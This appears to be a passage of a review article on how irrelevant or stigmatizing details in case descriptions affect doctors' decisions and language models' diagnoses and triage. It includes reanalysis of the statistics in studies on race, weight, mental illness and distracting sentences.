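### Judgemental wording in the notes

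Doctors can also form an opinion of a patient from a colleague's notes before meeting the patient. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu and colleagues randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same man, who had sickle cell disease and was in pain. According to ECRI's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, the stigmatizing note called him "narcotic dependent", mentioned that his girlfriend was sitting on his bed with her shoes on, and quoted him as having "pain up in my arms and legs", while the neutral note described the pain medicines he took.

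Attitudes towards the patient averaged 20.3 after the stigmatizing note and 25.1 after the neutral one, on a scale from 7 to 35. Residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored for intensity from 2 to 7. Intensity averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. These figures come from a published correction to the paper.

A difference of 0.6 on that scale is modest, and the treatment questions measured how intensive the treatment was, not whether it was correct. But the man's illness was the same in both notes, so the residents had no good reason to treat his pain differently. Some readers may have taken "narcotic dependent" as medical information, but that would be a reason to give him more medication, since patients who regularly take opioids often need a larger dose to get the same relief. The two notes also differed in several phrases, so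 the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference in treatment.

HealthLeaders reports that even trainees who identified the language as stigmatizing tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively. Residents also had more negative attitudes than students. One of the researchers suggested that attitudes worsen during training, though the study compared separate groups of students and residents and did not follow anyone over time.

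Wording may have similar effects in addiction. ECRI mentions a study in which physicians were more likely to blame a "substance abuser" for his condition than a patient "having a substance use disorder". Blame doesn't necessarily lead to worse treatment. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to examine how stigmatizing language and the medical school curriculum may influence trainees' decisions about such patients.

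*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found little sign that stigmatizing language affected treatment in 221 hospital stays. Patients whose notes contained it were not significantly more or less likely than the others to start medication for addiction, leave against medical advice or return within 30 days, and their care cost a similar amount. But most of the language consisted of terms like "substance abuse", which are much milder than the language in Goddu's note, and the hospital had a strong addiction service.

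Notes as loaded as Goddu's are probably uncommon. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports stigmatizing wording about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in 1 in 40 admission notes. That is likely an underestimate, because the researchers searched only for well-documented phrases. They found such wording more often in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients.

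### Mental illness and free medical care

Yamauchi, Shiga and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*, surveyed 207 residents at five Japanese teaching hospitals. Each resident read eight cases, all about a 55-year-old man. He had a known diagnosis, such as pneumonia or heart failure, in four cases and only a symptom, such as chest pain or dizziness, in the other four.

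One group of residents read eight cases, four of them with added background. Two of these mentioned a history of schizophrenia, and two said that the man received free medical care, which Japan provides to its poorest people. Most of the cases with added background also said that he visited the hospital often. A second group read the same eight cases with the background added to the other four instead. After each case, the residents answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a scan, admit the man or book a follow-up visit. Six senior doctors had decided which answers were appropriate.

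The residents made significantly worse decisions when the man had schizophrenia than when the case gave no background. When Yamauchi and colleagues split the cases, the difference was significant for cases with only a symptom but not for cases with a known diagnosis. A label may have more influence when a doctor has less information. Receiving free care had no significant effect on the decisions, although the residents liked both the free-care patients and those with schizophrenia less. Since most of the free-care cases also mentioned frequent visits, frequent visits alone probably don't explain the result for schizophrenia.

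The paper also reports a highly significant overall effect of background, but the test has seven degrees of freedom, as a comparison of eight cases would, so it may largely show that some cases were harder than others. The direct comparison between schizophrenia and no background is better evidence.

Schizophrenia can be medically relevant here, although Yamauchi and colleagues call this kind of background "medically unrelated". Some antipsychotic drugs lower blood pressure when a person stands up, which can cause dizziness. That gives doctors more reason to investigate and arrange a follow-up, but the residents tended to do less.

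Residents also did more for patients they liked. For the man with palpitations, 83% of residents with a favourable impression of him would book a follow-up visit, compared with 27% of those with an unfavourable one. But doing more isn't always better. One of the men had bleeding in the upper gut with a Blatchford score of 1, low enough that such patients can often go home. Even so, 36% of the residents who liked him would have arranged an emergency endoscopy, compared with 6% of those who disliked him, so for that decision he was probably better off with the second group.

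Liberati and colleagues describe a similar but smaller effect, or possibly no effect. Physicians tried to diagnose a patient who had pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb enough vitamin B12. They were right 59.4% of the time when the case did not mention depression and 40.7% when it did. The gap is large but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15), so the sample was evidently small. It was significant only among physicians who ordered few tests, and subgroup results like that often fail to hold up. Lack of vitamin B12 can cause depression, so the depression was, if anything, a clue to the right answer.

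### Body weight

Hebl and Xu (2001), in *Weighing the care*, asked physicians about a patient with migraine and varied the patient's weight and sex. Sehrawat, Aslan and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *The impact of patient weight status on healthcare students' attitudes*. The physicians had more negative attitudes towards heavier patients and rated them as less disciplined and less able to look after themselves. They expected to spend less time with these patients but recommended more tests, mostly for weight-related problems rather than the migraine. The patient's sex did not significantly affect the physicians' attitudes.

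Weight can be essential to some questions about headaches. Headaches caused by high pressure around the brain occur mainly in women with obesity, and some drugs that prevent migraine also cause weight gain. A few extra tests may therefore have been reasonable. A shorter appointment is harder to justify, especially if the doctor thinks the patient needs more tests.

Sehrawat and colleagues ran similar experiments with British students and found more negative attitudes but no difference in time. They randomly assigned 281 midwifery students to read about a pregnant woman with nausea who was of healthy weight, overweight or obese. In a second experiment, 255 dental students read about a patient with discoloured teeth. The attitude scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more stigmatizing attitudes.

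| Measure | Healthy weight | Overweight | Obese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwifery students' attitudes | 16.7 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Midwifery students' planned time, minutes | 20.8 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Dental students' attitudes | 37.6 | 45.0 | 42.1 |
| Dental students' planned time, minutes | 50.6 | 56.0 | 51.1 |
| Dental students giving lifestyle advice | 27.5% | 50.8% | 46.2% |

The midwifery students had significantly worse attitudes only towards the overweight woman, by less than four points out of 100. The dental students had significantly worse attitudes towards both heavier patients. Neither group planned to spend significantly more or less time with heavier patients.

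The lifestyle advice is the clearest sign that weight changed what the students would do. Some advice about habits was reasonable, since the dental patient drank tea or coffee every day, which can stain teeth. But the patient had the same habits at every weight, so the weight must have prompted the extra advice about diet and exercise. However, one researcher sorted all the answers into dental and lifestyle advice, so the percentages depend on that person's judgement.

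### Race, sex and cardiac catheterization

The best-known experiment on social labels is *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, by Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999). They recruited 720 primary care physicians at two medical conferences. Each physician watched a recorded interview with one patient who had chest pain, saw test results and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a doctor passes a thin tube to the heart to look for narrowed arteries. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (black or white), sex and age (55 or 70).

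Schulman and colleagues reported an odds ratio of referral of 0.6 for black patients compared with white patients, and the same for women compared with men. Journalists took this to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer black patients and women.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (1999), in *Misunderstandings about the Effects of Race and Sex on Physicians' Referrals for Cardiac Catheterization*, showed why this was wrong. The table gives the referral rates they used and the odds calculated from them.

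| Patients | Referred | Not referred | Odds of referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| White women | 90.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| Black men | 90.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| Black women | 78.8% | 21.2% | 3.7 |
| All black patients | 84.7% | 15.3% | 5.5 |

The odds are the share of patients referred divided by the share not referred. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, while a risk ratio compares the shares directly. For black patients compared with white patients:

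odds ratio = 5.5 ÷ 9.6 = 0.57

risk ratio = 84.7 ÷ 90.6 = 0.93

Doctors were therefore about 7% less likely to refer black patients, not 40%. Odds ratios and risk ratios are close when an event is rare, but they can be far apart when it happens to nine in ten patients. The journal's editors later said that they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract.

Doctors referred black men and white women as often as white men, and referred only black women less often. The averages for black patients and for women were lower only because both included black women, so it was misleading to report separate effects of race and sex.

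Black women were 13% less likely than the other patients to get a referral, and more than twice as likely to go without one (21.2% compared with 9.4%). If 180 physicians, a quarter of the total, assessed each group of patients, about 21 more of them withheld a referral from black women than from white men.

Doctors did not refer white women less often than men, so the lower rate for black women can't be explained by a belief that coronary disease is less likely in women, which could have justified fewer referrals. An effect of the actors is harder to rule out. Only two women played the black female patients, so something in one woman's performance, such as how worried she seemed, might have lowered the rate.

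### How often experiments find no effect

FitzGerald and Hurst (2017), in *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 42 studies from 2003 to 2013, 35 of which found evidence of bias. Of the 25 studies that used paired vignettes, 20 found some effect.

These figures probably overstate how consistent the evidence is. Eight of the vignette papers appear to analyse the same data, from an experiment in which doctors in up to three countries watched films of patients with symptoms of heart disease. If those papers count as one study, 13 of 18 found an effect. The review also counts a difference in any outcome as an effect, whether in the diagnosis, the treatment or the number of questions the doctor asked, so a study with many outcomes is more likely to find one by chance. FitzGerald and Hurst acknowledge that studies with null results may have gone unpublished.

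The five vignette studies that found no bias all looked at race. Two also looked at sex, and found that neither race nor sex affected whether doctors diagnosed depression. Another of the five found no effect of race on whether 2,872 emergency physicians prescribed opioids, but the physicians prescribed slightly more when the vignette included socially desirable information about the patient. The increase was 4% for migraine and 6% for back pain.

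One of the five shows that difficult behaviour doesn't always lead to less treatment. In it, 382 physicians answered questions about opioids for back pain, and some of the patients were belligerent or asked for a specific drug. The physicians were more likely to prescribe a higher dose or a stronger opioid to black patients who behaved this way than to black patients who did not. They were slightly less likely to do so for white patients who behaved this way than for white patients who did not.

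FitzGerald and Hurst suggest why some studies might have missed a bias. For example, the study of emergency physicians showed each physician patients of three ethnicities, which may have revealed the study's purpose. This is plausible, but studies that found a bias deserve the same scrutiny.

Some differences in doctors' decisions between groups could be justified if the disease is more common in one group. FitzGerald and Hurst describe a test of this idea, prompted by evidence that doctors are less certain of heart disease in women. Researchers asked 256 physicians how common the disease was in men and women. These estimates did not explain how certain the physicians were about the individual patient, so they did not seem to be basing their judgments on how common they thought the disease was.

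Meidert, Höglinger and colleagues (2025) report a more recent null result in *Unconscious bias in students of health professions*. They analysed the answers of 422 Swiss students of nursing, physiotherapy and related subjects. Each student read three short hospital scenarios. The researchers randomly varied the patient's sex, age, job, name (Swiss or foreign) and sexual orientation and, in two of the scenarios, whether the illness was physical or mental. The students said, for example, how likely they were to help at once or how well they expected to get on with the patient.

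None of the six characteristics had a consistent effect. The students answered eight questions, which makes 47 comparisons. Four of these showed statistically significant differences, but two or three would do so by chance alone. Meidert and colleagues also think the four differences are probably random.

The study is good evidence about these students' stated willingness to help, but it provides little evidence about doctors' diagnoses. Choosing whether to postpone a break to help a patient is a decision about kindness and doesn't require interpreting symptoms. The sample included no medical students, 91.5% of participants were women, and only about a fifth of invited students took part. Most answers were also near the favourable end of the scale, which left little room for differences to show.

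### Can participants hide their bias?

Participants who realise that an experiment is about prejudice may answer more carefully than usual. In 7 of the 42 studies that FitzGerald and Hurst reviewed, researchers told participants the purpose, and another 16 studies did not specify whether they had. Schulman and colleagues reduced the risk by showing each physician only one patient, so no physician could compare a black patient with a white one.

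The order of the questions matters as well. Harris, Cormack and colleagues (2016), in *Development and testing of study tools and methods to examine ethnic bias*, designed a study of New Zealand medical students in which patients were randomly presented as Māori or of European descent. The students answered the clinical questions before they took tests of unconscious association and answered direct questions about their views of the two groups.

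It is less clear how much the results change when participants guess a study's purpose. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, 7 of 39 students guessed the aim, and their accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the rest. But seven people are too few to show much, and students have less reason to be embarrassed about being swayed by a suggested diagnosis than about prejudice.

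Participants can hide a bias more easily when a study measures attitudes or willingness to help than when it tests diagnosis. A doctor who suspects that a study is about race can decide to refer every patient, and a student can rate every patient as pleasant. But a resident who realises that a study is about rude patients still has to recognise an overactive thyroid, so the experiments on disruptive patients are less open to this problem. A null result on willingness to help is therefore weaker evidence of no bias than a null result on diagnostic accuracy.

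### From written cases to real patients

According to Medical Xpress, the researchers who ran the disruptive-patient experiments suspect that the effect is stronger in real life. That seems plausible, since a threat from someone in the room is more upsetting than a written one. But a doctor in a clinic can also ask more questions, order a test or talk to a colleague, any of which might correct a poor first impression. The experiments don't show which matters more.

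Short written cases can also miss effects that longer ones detect. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, which found no detectable effect of suggested diagnoses, compares its method with those of earlier experiments. In some, physicians spent three paid hours on nine computerised patients, asking an average of 19 questions about each. In another, researchers filmed physicians seeing 12 actors over two days. The later study gave each physician only one or two short scenarios, and the wide variation in answers between scenarios may have hidden a real effect. Participants may also have taken the task less seriously.

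More realistic methods can have the opposite problem. In one of the studies with null results in FitzGerald and Hurst's review, 33 hospital physicians treated actors playing black and white patients with advanced cancer. The physicians made the same treatment decisions for both groups, but they may have behaved better than usual because they knew observers were watching.

FitzGerald and Hurst find the studies of real consultations the most convincing. In three of these, doctors took a test that uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations with race, and black patients rated the quality of their visits. The patients generally gave worse ratings to doctors who showed more bias on the test, although in one study this pattern also depended on the doctors' openly stated attitudes. The evidence that such scores predict medical decisions is weaker, and their review cites several later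 studies that found no link.

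## Do language models make the same mistakes on the same cases?

Irrelevant details mislead language models as well as doctors, and the wrong answer is often the one the detail suggests. But the direct comparison on the residents' cases covers very few cases and used models that are now obsolete. Larger tests show that stronger models are harder to distract, though a single remark can still change a 2026 model's advice.

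### ChatGPT on the residents' cases

In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 on 42 vignettes from five earlier experiments with 265 Dutch medical residents. In three experiments, the misleading material was in the case itself, as a distracting feature or a disruptive patient. In the other two, residents saw it before the case. One group judged a suggested diagnosis for another patient, and the other rated a Wikipedia page about an infection such as Legionnaires' disease. Both groups then diagnosed patients whose illnesses resembled the disease they had just considered but were different.

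ChatGPT was given the same instructions as the residents and had to give diagnoses without explanations. The last column of the table shows ChatGPT 4.0's score as a number of cases.

| Version | Residents | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 | Cases ChatGPT 4.0 got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting feature | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 7 of 12 |
| Feature at the beginning | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 3 of 12 |
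| Feature at the end | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.34 | about 4 of 12 |
| Neutral patient, family medicine | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |
| Disruptive patient, family medicine | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 3 of 6 |
| Neutral patient, internal medicine | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 5 of 8 |
| Disruptive patient, internal medicine | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 of 8 |
| No look-alike patient beforehand | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 of 8, or 3 of 4 |
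| Look-alike patient beforehand | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 of 8, or 3 of 4 |
| No related Wikipedia page beforehand | 0.70 | – | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| Related Wikipedia page beforehand | 0.56 | – | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |

When the misleading material was inside the case, ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the residents and 9 for ChatGPT 3.5. Some of its wrong answers were the diseases that the distracting features suggested, though the paper doesn't count them. Material that came before the case misled the residents but made no difference to the model. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT is sensitive to bias within a case but not to bias from the situation around it.

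### How much can so few cases show?

In both experiments, ChatGPT 4.0 got one fewer case right when the patients were disruptive, dropping from four out of six to three in one and from five out of eight to four in the other. The published tables don't show which cases changed, so the model may have lost two correct answers and gained one.

The scores also suggest that running each case 50 times added little information. Fifty runs of 12 cases give 600 answers, so a score could take almost any value between 0 and 1. But 19 of the 20 scores for the two models match a whole number of cases out of 12, and the other (0.34) is very close to 4 of 12 (0.33). Either the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each case, or the table counts each case only once.

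Repeated runs show whether a changed diagnosis is stable or a fluke. But fifty answers about six rude patients can't show what would happen with a seventh.

A simple calculation treats each case as one observation. If the added details do no harm, a case whose result changes is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance that four changed cases all go the same way is then 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. This is the result for early distracting features, provided that no case improved. Adding the two cases with disruptive patients makes six changes in the same direction, which has a probability of about 3%. So there is some evidence that misleading details inside a case made ChatGPT 4.0 less accurate, but most of it comes from the distracting features, and only two cases involve rudeness.

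The paper's own statistical tests instead compare the model's scores with the residents' scores, and they found no significant difference in any of the three experiments with material inside the case. Multiplying each of the model's scores by 72, the number of residents, exactly reproduces the published result for distracting features (a chi-square of 5.47), so the test in effect treats ChatGPT as 72 separate doctors. Even if that were acceptable, the lack of a significant difference would not show that the model was as biased as the residents.

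The evidence that look-alike patients don't mislead the model is weak for the same reason. In the Wikipedia experiment the model diagnosed only four cases, so each counted for 25 percentage points. The residents' accuracy fell by only 14, and an effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed in the model. In the other experiment, Schmidt and colleagues did try to provoke the error by telling ChatGPT to keep the earlier patients in mind and then asking whether the new ones resembled them, but its diagnoses stayed the same.

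The experiments on residents used the same few cases, so they share part of this weakness, but they showed the effect across dozens of doctors. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these vignettes on newer models, so the evidence on newer models comes from other tests.

### Irrelevant sentences in exam questions

Benchmarks avoid the shortage of cases by adding a sentence to each of many exam questions. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write clinically meaningless sentences containing a medical term from one of the wrong answers. Some sentences used the term as a joke or in another sense, such as a remark that the patient's star sign is Cancer. Others attributed the condition to a third party, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

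The added sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model. The average drop was about 4% for commercial models and 11% for general-purpose open models, which anyone can download. Models that did better on the original questions tended to lose less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were the most robust.

GPT-4o's explanations show how it used some of the added sentences. In a question about a boy with a urinary infection, the added sentence was a joke about a mystery novel as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o described the joke as a direct clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, though it noted that the virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections. In another question, an aunt mentioned a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o counted this as evidence that the patient had low blood sugar.

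No doctors answered the altered questions, so the benchmark can't support Vishwanath and colleagues' conclusion that models lack doctors' ability to filter out irrelevant information. Few doctors would be misled by the absurd sentence about the fish, but many residents were misled by the plausible mention of painkillers in the stomach cancer case, so the two kinds of detail may well test different weaknesses.

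Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made a harsher benchmark in *EXCISE*. For each question, they had a model write up to eight distracting sentences for every wrong answer, then kept the sentence that pushed that same model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Nine other open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points of accuracy with these sentences added. Writing out the reasoning first didn't prevent the drop. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, fell from 77.5% to 57.0%.

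Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought any of the added sentences changed the correct answer. The losses are therefore real errors, but the sentences were chosen to cause them, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the usual effect of a stray remark. The nine models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Reassurance from friends and family

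A friend's opinion is a more realistic distraction. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and gave each to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions. Half the versions included a remark meant to anchor the answer, either false reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, or a false alarm. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

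The doctors who set the answers accepted two neighbouring levels in half the vignettes. In these, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a remark and 8 of 240 without one, so shifts were four times as common with a remark. These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 11.7, from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette.

According to the abstract, these shifts happened when family or friends minimised symptoms, and most were towards less urgent care. The majority was 21 of 40 shifts, and eight of the 40 occurred without any remark. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. The remarks clearly had some influence, but mostly on decisions where either choice was reasonable.

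The remarks showed no sign of causing harm in cases with only one correct answer. Among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 with a remark and 20 of 112 without one, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. That difference could easily be chance. But the figures combine false reassurance with false alarms, so they could hide a harmful effect of reassurance.

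News coverage focused on another result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies. This result has little to do with non-essential personal details. The 64 answers came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. In a separate test, ChatGPT Health sent every patient with a stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency department.

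The required answer format also affects this figure. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six newer models the standard version of the same four vignettes. The models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies in the original format. When the cases were written in a patient's words, they under-triaged 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. In the free answers, the models typically advised the patient to see someone that day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two of the six models also graded the answers, and they classed this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as an error.

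Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the anchoring remarks on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, using all 16 versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results. The table shows how many times each model chose the emergency department.

| Model and case | Without a remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
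| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The drop from eight to one is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the clearest sign that an idle remark can still change a recent model's decision on something important. But the eight versions differ only in the patient's race, sex and whether they faced a barrier to care, so they are again a single case. The weakness may also be specific to one model, since GPT-5.2 ignored the same remarks and ChatGPT Health sent all 16 versions of this ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department.

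A patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis seems to have a larger effect, at least on older models. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. When the patient insisted on a wrong explanation, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% and GPT-3.5's from 64.0% to 25.0%. The patient also played down facts that contradicted the explanation, so the experiment tests the effect of a slanted history more than that of a single irrelevant remark.

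Zuo and colleagues point out that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. But each question had three wrong answers, so a third of random errors would match, and the patient's belief was the wrong answer that already looked the most plausible. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the patients influenced the models.

### Hobbies, eye colour and psychiatric risk

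Some details don't suggest any answer, like the remark in the lawyer's case that no particular food disagreed with him. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether such details change a model's estimate of the risk that a psychiatric patient will need hospital care. They invented 50 patients with 15 basic facts each, including a diagnosis and a depression score. They then added facts such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate, five at a time, up to 50 more. Four models scored every version five times under each of four differently worded instructions, giving 44,000 answers.

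The abstract reports a significant effect for all models and instructions. In the paper's table, however, scores drifted significantly further from their starting point as facts accumulated in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction, or in 8 by the stricter threshold that Panda and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini's scores drifted under all four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drifted under two, or one by the stricter threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's drifted under one, or none by the stricter threshold.

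Panda and colleagues also found that the first five facts caused the largest jump. Part of that jump is probably an artefact of random variation between runs. They measured the size of the change from the original score and ignored its direction, so this variation always counts as a change. The original profile has a change of zero by definition, so the full effect of the variation appears in the first new version. A second set of runs on the unchanged profile would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

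The models gave reasons that sound like moral judgements. They lowered the risk score when a patient donated blood or picked up litter, and one answer raised it for having a driving licence, on the grounds that this was a barrier to getting care. But the instructions asked for numerical contributions to the score, which was likely to make the models use every fact. Some of the extra facts, such as exercise and relationship status, can also matter in psychiatry, so a small change in the score may be reasonable.

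### Anchoring on the patient's first complaint

Residents did worst when the distracting feature came at the beginning of a complex case, and models may also give too much weight to how a case opens. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models rated the urgency at five points as each conversation went on.

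Srirag and colleagues measured how closely the models' ratings agreed with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Large errors lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the full written record. They scored much lower in conversation, and improved little, if at all, after the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint.

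Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the same conversations as the models. Both the clinicians and the models could wait for more information before committing to a rating. The clinicians waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. This gap is far larger than the one between residents and ChatGPT, and missing information can't explain it, since the clinicians read the same text.

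The models listed later warning signs when asked, but the signs didn't improve their ratings. In the four open models, the typical probability of the correct rating fell by a factor of roughly two to six between the first point and the last. Agreement with the correct ratings changed much less, so the models were apparently giving wrong answers with greater certainty. Similarly, some doctors in the previous experiments grew surer of a first diagnosis on the basis of worthless information.

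To locate the cause, Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversation. Removing the opening turns changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings, but removing later turns barely changed it. When they moved the opening turns to the end, agreement returned to its usual level once the models reached those turns. This suggests that the models depend on the complaint in the opening turns, wherever it appears. Shuffling all the turns also changed the results, so order has some effect.

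The problem here is giving too little weight to everything except the main complaint. This differs from being distracted by a non-essential detail, because the main complaint is essential. But in the earlier calculation with stomach cancer and an ulcer, giving too little weight to the other details turned a misleading hint into a wrong diagnosis.

### Why would a text predictor use an idle detail?

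Researchers partly understand how absurd sentences cause language models to make mistakes. The models use attention, which lets them draw on earlier words as they process each word. Hong and colleagues blocked attention to the added sentence in four open models, so the models could not draw on it when processing later text. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, almost exactly their score on the original questions.

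They also tried sentences that pointed to the correct answer, which raised accuracy to 78.5%. Blocking these sentences brought it back to 65.0%. The models were treating each sentence as evidence for whichever answer it brought up. If the extra text had simply confused them, both kinds of sentence would have lowered accuracy.

This can happen even when a model has identified the sentence as irrelevant. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, an aunt says that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. A small Llama model described the parrot as a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop-shaped blood cells. In 78 to 93% of the questions where the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, that sentence was also the worst fit with the rest of the case in the models' internal representations. A plausible distraction, such as painkillers or a father's ulcer in a description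 of stomach trouble, probably wouldn't stand out in this way.

Explanations of why training produces this behaviour are still conjecture. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT has learned how often concepts occur together, so that painkillers and a family history of ulcers make "peptic ulcer" a more probable answer. This is plausible, and using such associations in diagnosis is, up to a point, good medical practice.

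Another possibility is that models could learn to treat anything mentioned as probably a clue, because people who write up cases mostly mention facts that matter, especially in exam questions. GPT-4o's treatment of the joke about DNA fits this idea, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, as Panda and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on case descriptions with and without a lot of irrelevant detail, then compare how easily each is distracted.

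Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to whatever comes last. In both examples they print, the distracting sentence comes just before the question, and Hong and colleagues always put it there, so neither benchmark separates the sentence's effect from that of its position. Position alone is unlikely to explain the other results, because ChatGPT 4.0 did slightly worse with a distracting feature at the beginning than at the end, and the triage models depended most on the opening complaint.

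The explanation for disruptive patients is the most speculative. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mistakes rudeness for a symptom. If so, its wrong diagnoses should be diseases that change behaviour, but they don't report whether the wrong diagnoses were of this kind, and there may have been only two to examine. The usual explanation for residents is that coping with a rude patient uses up attention they need for the symptoms, which has no obvious equivalent in a model.

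A model also cannot skim the rest of a case after an early guess, as the hurried students may have done, because it processes the whole text before it writes the first word of its answer. A model that reasons in writing could still settle on a diagnosis in its first few lines and spend the rest defending it. Researchers could check for this by recording when the final diagnosis first appears.

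## Do labels for race, income, housing or sexuality change a model's recommendations?

Social labels sometimes change what language models recommend, but most of the changes are small and their direction differs between studies. Homelessness has the clearest effect. Race and sex had almost no effect in the most careful recent test, which dealt with pain. Some of the more alarming figures include random variation between runs, and others come from labels that also carry medical information.

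### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

In the best-known study, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (April 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers combined each case with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health. The researchers compared these recommendations with the models' answers to the same cases without social labels, and with what doctors would recommend.

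The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that they recommended urgent treatment, invasive procedures and mental health assessments far more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

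A label's effect is the difference between a model's answers with and without it. The "six to seven times" figure instead compares the model's answers with clinical need, as judged by doctors, so it shows whether the answers were appropriate but doesn't isolate the label's effect. In an invented example, doctors would refer 5% of patients, while a model refers 25% of unlabelled patients and 32% of gay patients. The model refers gay patients at more than six times the doctors' rate, but the label raises the model's own rate by only about a quarter. Models that refer too many patients of every kind would produce this pattern.

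The result for scans is easier to call a bias, because a patient's income is a poor predictor of what a scan will find. It is less clear who got the worse care, since an unnecessary scan would have exposed the high-income patient to radiation and false alarms.

### Opioids for acute pain

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study pain treatment in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in patients with cancer. Each case had 34 versions, including one without a social label, and the models answered ten questions about each version, for a total of 3.4 million answers. The table shows some of the results for patients without cancer.

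| Measure | No label | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended | 37.7% | 41.0% (Black and homeless) | 35.7% (middle income) |
| Anxiety treatment needed | 35% | 39% (Black and homeless) | 33% (heterosexual) |
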